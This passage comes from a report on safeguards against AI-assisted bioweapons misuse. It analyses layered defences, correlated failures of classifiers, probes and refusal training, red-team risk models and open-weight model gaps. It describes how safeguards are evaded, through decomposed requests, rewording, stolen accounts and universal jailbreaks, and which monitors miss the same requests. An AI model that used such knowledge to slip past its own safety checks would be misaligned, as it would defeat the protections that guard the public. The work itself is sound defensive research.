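*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) makes a related comparison without human participants, examining how a biology assistant's answers change with the safeguards placed between the user and the model. Two of the six set-ups in its second experiment met the researchers' targets. In both, the model supplier's safeguards produced the 55.3-point improvement. The researchers' extra checks changed the score by −4.3 points in one case and not at all in the other, which suggests that adding more checks doesn't necessarily add protection. But the study defines uplift as a change in benchmark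 scores and makes no claim about what people could do.

A classifier may also have made little difference in the laboratory trial, because the models helped most with growing cells, which thousands of harmless laboratories do every day. A classifier built to recognise weapons work should let most such questions through. One that blocks nearly all research biology, like Anthropic's for its public Fable model, would probably stop more of them while hindering honest users much more.

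### From text to harm

Even the laboratory trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project. Outside a trial, a novice would have to get a laboratory and materials without attracting attention.

One of the materials is synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from specialised companies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls it the most promising point for intervention, because an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. A company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms, check the buyer, and refuse to ship. Unlike a classifier, the company doesn't have to infer someone's plans from the wording of a question.

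The weakness of screening is its incomplete coverage. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide visibly screen their orders, though others may screen without announcing it. Many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, aren't required to screen, often because their governments haven't yet considered the issue. If one company turns a buyer away, the buyer can try another, much as participants in the written study could switch models.

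Because no single measure is sufficient, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends several layers of defence and names safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical points. RAND published a more detailed strategy in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the strategy has nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, make the materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told Axios that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

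*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also combines safeguards in AI tools with safeguards outside them. Its priorities include removing information from AI tools and filtering the input and output of specialised programs for designing proteins and genomes. They also include enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, and checking records of how a sequence was created before anyone synthesises it.

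In a layered defence like this, a model's safeguards don't have to stop every attempt on their own. Their specific role is to withhold help with planning and troubleshooting, which don't require ordering anything from a supplier. In the laboratory trial, about half of the people who tried cloning made mistakes in planning, before their manual skill could decide the outcome. As models get better at planning, safeguards will have more uplift to prevent.

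## How much protection the barriers give together

A dangerous request to a closed-weight model usually has to get past several barriers, such as a classifier that reads the request, the model's refusal training and a check on the answer. An extra barrier adds more protection when it catches requests that the others miss.

If three barriers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of those requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three.

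Now suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous requests defeat all three barriers for a common reason, while each barrier still misses 10 per cent overall. Each must then miss about 5.3 per cent of the other requests, and the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

That is 5 per cent, or 50 times as much. Testing each barrier separately would give the same results in both cases, and a fourth barrier with the same weakness would still let the 5 per cent through.

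Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two barriers. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of requests, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two barriers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both barriers miss exactly the same requests. If each barrier misses 10 per cent of requests, both miss 1 per cent when ρ is 0, 5.5 per cent when it is 0.5, and 10 per cent when it is 1. A second barrier therefore helps unless the overlap is complete, but it may help much less than multiplying the two rates suggests.

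False alarms add up across barriers. If three barriers each block a different 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 0.15 per cent.

### Which barriers fail together

Decomposition is the clearest common cause of failure, because a request that looks harmless should pass refusal training and classifiers alike.

Refusal training and classifiers may also share blind spots, because developers train both on examples of dangerous requests. A probe is even less independent of the model it protects, since it reads that model's activations. If those activations don't represent a request as dangerous, the probe has little to detect.

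Data filtering and unlearning probably overlap, because a developer is likely to use the same list of dangerous topics for both, and neither stops a user from pasting the missing knowledge into the prompt. Identity checks and reviews of account history can both fail if someone steals a login from an approved laboratory and asks the kind of questions its staff ask. Publishing a model's weights removes every barrier on the developer's service at once.

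A classifier and a training-data filter are a more promising pair, because a jailbreak that gets a request past the classifier doesn't supply knowledge the model never learned. Screening of DNA orders doesn't depend on the model.

### What tests of layered defences found

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concludes that layering flawed safeguards can protect much better than any one of them alone, but that rapid development makes it hard to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work. Two studies from 2026 measured how much safeguards overlap.

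Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, examined whether monitors catch the requests that a model would otherwise answer. Karne prepared three wordings of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same, and sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. The model answered 12 of the requests at least once in one wording and 340 in another.

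Seven monitors, each set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary harmless requests, were weakest on the requests that the model answered. With the wording that worked best, a probe on the model's activations missed 57 per cent of all the requests but 79 per cent of those the model answered. As a result, 42 per cent of the requests got past both the probe and the refusal training, compared with the 30 per cent expected if the two had failed independently.

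Combining monitors helped little. The model refused 344 requests in one wording but answered them in another, and the best single monitor missed 153 of these. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The best pair missed 108 but raised more false alarms. When Karne allowed the best single monitor as many false alarms, it missed 116. All seven monitors together, held to the original false-alarm rate, missed 184. Better training helped much more than combining monitors. After Karne trained one of them on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89 per cent of the requests that the model answered, up from 24 per cent.

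Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks on two small models from 2023, first separately and then together. On the less cautious model, 74 per cent of attacks succeeded without safeguards. One guard classifier cut this to 3 per cent and another safeguard cut it to 65 per cent, while the other five made no measurable difference. The combined protection therefore came almost entirely from that classifier, which let through 19 per cent of a second kind of attack.

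The researchers also used the separate tests to estimate how many attacks would get past the full stack. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60 per cent of a set of harmless test requests, but it refused 83 per cent. Much of the overlap between safeguards arose because some requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was used. Both models are old and weak, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the case for testing the whole stack still applies.

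Developers need to test each layer of safeguards as well as the whole stack, because testing only the whole stack can hide a broken layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from October 2026, when SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's model before its release. An early version with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time, so the classifiers had hidden the model's own failure to refuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

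### From hours of evasion to expected harm

Even an accurate figure for how many requests get through isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate the harm for a hypothetical developer, based on how much time safeguards add for a novice.

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the main steps of a dangerous project. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The results give a curve for each attacker that relates hours of work to requests answered.

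The curves give a conservative estimate of what novices could do only if the red team is at least as capable and motivated as they are. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with proven skill, paying them large bonuses for success, and making sure they own no shares in the company. The red team may take the requests in any order, which makes its task easier than a novice's. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the requests, so it can't tailor the defences to the test.

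Constant bans would interrupt the attackers' work, so the developer lets them continue and tells them when it would have banned them. It then adds the time a separate team needed to get a new account past the identity checks.

The risk model combines these results with experts' estimates. Let t be the time a novice puts into an attempt, f(t) the distribution of that time among novices, a the expected number of attempts a year, and D the average damage if one succeeds. Three curves give the chance of success after time t: p_none without a model, p_pre with an unguarded model, and p_post with a guarded one. The expected damage per year without a model, and with the guarded one, is

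R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The uplift that remains after safeguards is the difference:

U = R(post) − R(none)

(One copy of the paper has p_pre in the formula for R(none). That must be a misprint, because it would count the unguarded model's help as part of the risk without a model.)

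The red team's results determine p_post. Let Q be the number of dangerous requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) the total number of days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Getting r answers takes r/Q days with an unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one. Under the formula, the novice has the same chance of success at the end of either period, so safeguards shift the whole curve of success over time later. They prevent harm if people give up before they would have succeeded.

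### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year at some harmful project, of which eight last one month and two last six months. If evading a guarded model's safeguards takes up half the time in each attempt, a six-month attempt gets only as far as a three-month attempt with an unguarded model.

| | Chance of success in one month | Chance of success in six months | Expected successes per year |
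|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
| Unguarded model | 0.5% | 4% | 0.12 |
| Guarded model | 0.2% | 2% | 0.056 |

For the guarded model, the last column is 10 × (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.056 successes per year, or about one every 18 years. The rate would be about one every eight years with the unguarded model and about one every 36 years with no model.

The model adds 0.092 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.028 with them. The safeguards therefore remove about 70 per cent of the uplift, even though anyone willing to spend the time can get past them.

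Novices who persist for six months make up a fifth of the attempts but account for about 70 per cent of the expected successes with the guarded model. If their share doubled to 40 per cent, the safeguards would still remove 68 per cent of the uplift, but the remaining uplift would rise from 0.028 to 0.046. A developer that has set a limit on expected harm would have to respond to that increase, even though its safeguards had not changed.

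### Keeping the estimate current

The time needed to evade safeguards can fall suddenly after release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore require their developer to release the model only if the estimated risk is below its limit, to keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available, and to correct any dangerous change within a month.

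A jailbreak bounty, which pays people who report working attacks, supports the continuous testing. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, describes such a programme as one source of continuous information about risk. For example, if participants used to need 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak and now need 20, the developer can update the risk model with the new figure.

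The hypothetical developer also repairs its safeguards every 24 hours by adding newly found jailbreaks to the training data of the model and its classifiers and updating both. A red team could get around this by using one jailbreak to get the whole set of requests answered within a day, but that approach wouldn't help a novice who can act on only a few answers a day. During tests, the developer therefore also repairs the safeguards after every three answered requests.

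Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices start their attempts at random times, and those already partway through keep their progress and continue as if the model were unguarded. Risk rises gradually because each attempt still takes time. With the example's settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit.

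The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline starts when the developer notices the danger, so the developer has about two months to notice. That is ample time to notice a jailbreak posted online, but possibly not one that a small group keeps to itself. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to attempt misuse.

The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call their one-month deadline arbitrary. They warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. In an extreme case, the developer in their example can restrict access to the model.

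### Is time the only cost?

The risk model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The most important assumption is that a language model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.

In some ways this understates the protection. A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, as some jailbreaks of Anthropic's older classifiers did. The risk model treats a jailbroken answer as equal to one from a model without safeguards if it scores as high, but graders can miss errors that would ruin a project. A ban or a report to the police can also frighten someone into giving up, rather than just delay them a few more days.

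In other ways the assumption overstates the protection. A novice who has to wait three weeks for a delivery can spend those weeks on jailbreaks without delaying the project. A novice could also save time by buying a working jailbreak, if someone sells one. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm, which no curve of success against time would capture.

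The number of attempts may not stay fixed either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models of cyberattacks. In seven of them, AI increased the total risk, and the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. The paper calls its results tentative, but they are a good reason not to hold the number of attempts or the damage constant. In the invented example, if the guarded model also led people to make 15 attempts a year instead of ten, the remaining uplift would double from 0.028 to 0.056.

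Another assumption is that a misuse attempt always takes at least two weeks to succeed. This seems more reasonable for a laboratory project than for a cyberattack, where a model can write a working program in minutes. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

They also assume that novices would send a guarded model the same requests in the same order as an unguarded one, and would gain nothing from more than a fixed number of requests per day. Real users can skip a question that the model keeps refusing, split it up, or have an AI agent send hundreds of requests overnight. They can also stop using the model, but the formula assumes that a novice never gives up on the jailbreak. If evasion takes long enough, the formula can therefore put the novice's chance of success below what it would have been without a model. A cautious developer should use the higher of the two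 chances.

The expected number of successes is the same whether attempts are independent or tend to succeed or fail together, as long as each attempt's chance of success doesn't change. But one novice who succeeds could publish instructions, which would raise the chances of everyone who tries later.

Finding numbers for the formulas may be the hardest part. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also bases its limits for misuse on expected harm. For cyberattacks, it could use incident data and tests in simulated networks, but it found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support a quantitative limit. Even the largest laboratory trial of novices left a wide range of effects possible. A developer can still use the risk model to compare two sets of safeguards or to find which unknowns matter most, but its total for biology is mostly expert judgement.

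### When another model will do

Clymer and colleagues compare using a guarded model with using no model at all, but a novice who can download an open-weight model has a better alternative than going without.

Suppose that, in the invented example, an unguarded open-weight model gives novices a 0.3 per cent chance of success in one month and 3 per cent in six. Expected successes would then be 0.084 a year, compared with 0.056 with the guarded model. Novices would have a better chance with the open-weight model, so the developer's safeguards would reduce expected successes only from 0.12 to 0.084 a year. They would prevent 39 per cent of the uplift instead of 70 per cent, and less if novices combined the two models. Once an open-weight model matched the best closed one, expected successes would return to 0.12 a year however good the developer's safeguards were.

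Safeguards on the best model therefore only prevent misuse of capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks. Researchers usually measure the gap between the two as the number of months since closed models first reached the open-weight model's level. Most current estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

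| What the researchers compared | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in July depended on the task. On 70 short exercises, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because there were far fewer simulated networks than short exercises. Safeguards hardly affected the tests of open-weight models.

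Models a few months apart can still differ greatly. Epoch AI likens the general gap of four months to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the British and American institutes but was still far behind the leaders on offensive tasks.

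The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may come from outside companies running open-weight models badly, which would make the models look weaker on private tests than they are. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

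None of these estimates measures the gap in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. RAND's biosecurity study, however, found open-weight and frontier models comparable.

For a novice, the alternative also has to be easy to obtain and run. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards in September 2026. Many of these models are probably small or old. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The scientists Anthropic banned in 2026 went to considerable trouble to use Claude although open-weight models were available, so the gap between Claude and those models evidently still mattered to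 some experts.

Existing alternatives also affect what developers decide to release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then comparing it with existing open and closed models. The comparison is sensible for one release because it isolates what that release adds. But if every developer reasons this way, each can add a little to what is freely available, raising the baseline for the next. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks doesn't cover open-source models, so outside review may not stop this.

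According to AISI, the gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a letter reported by CBS News that defenders need open-weight models for the same purpose.

Preparation of this kind also reduces the risk from models that nobody guards, because in the risk model, stronger defences outside the AI system lower an attack's chance of success or the damage it does, whichever AI model the attacker uses. If such measures halved every chance of success in the invented example, the expected number of successes with the open-weight model would fall from 0.084 to 0.042 a year.
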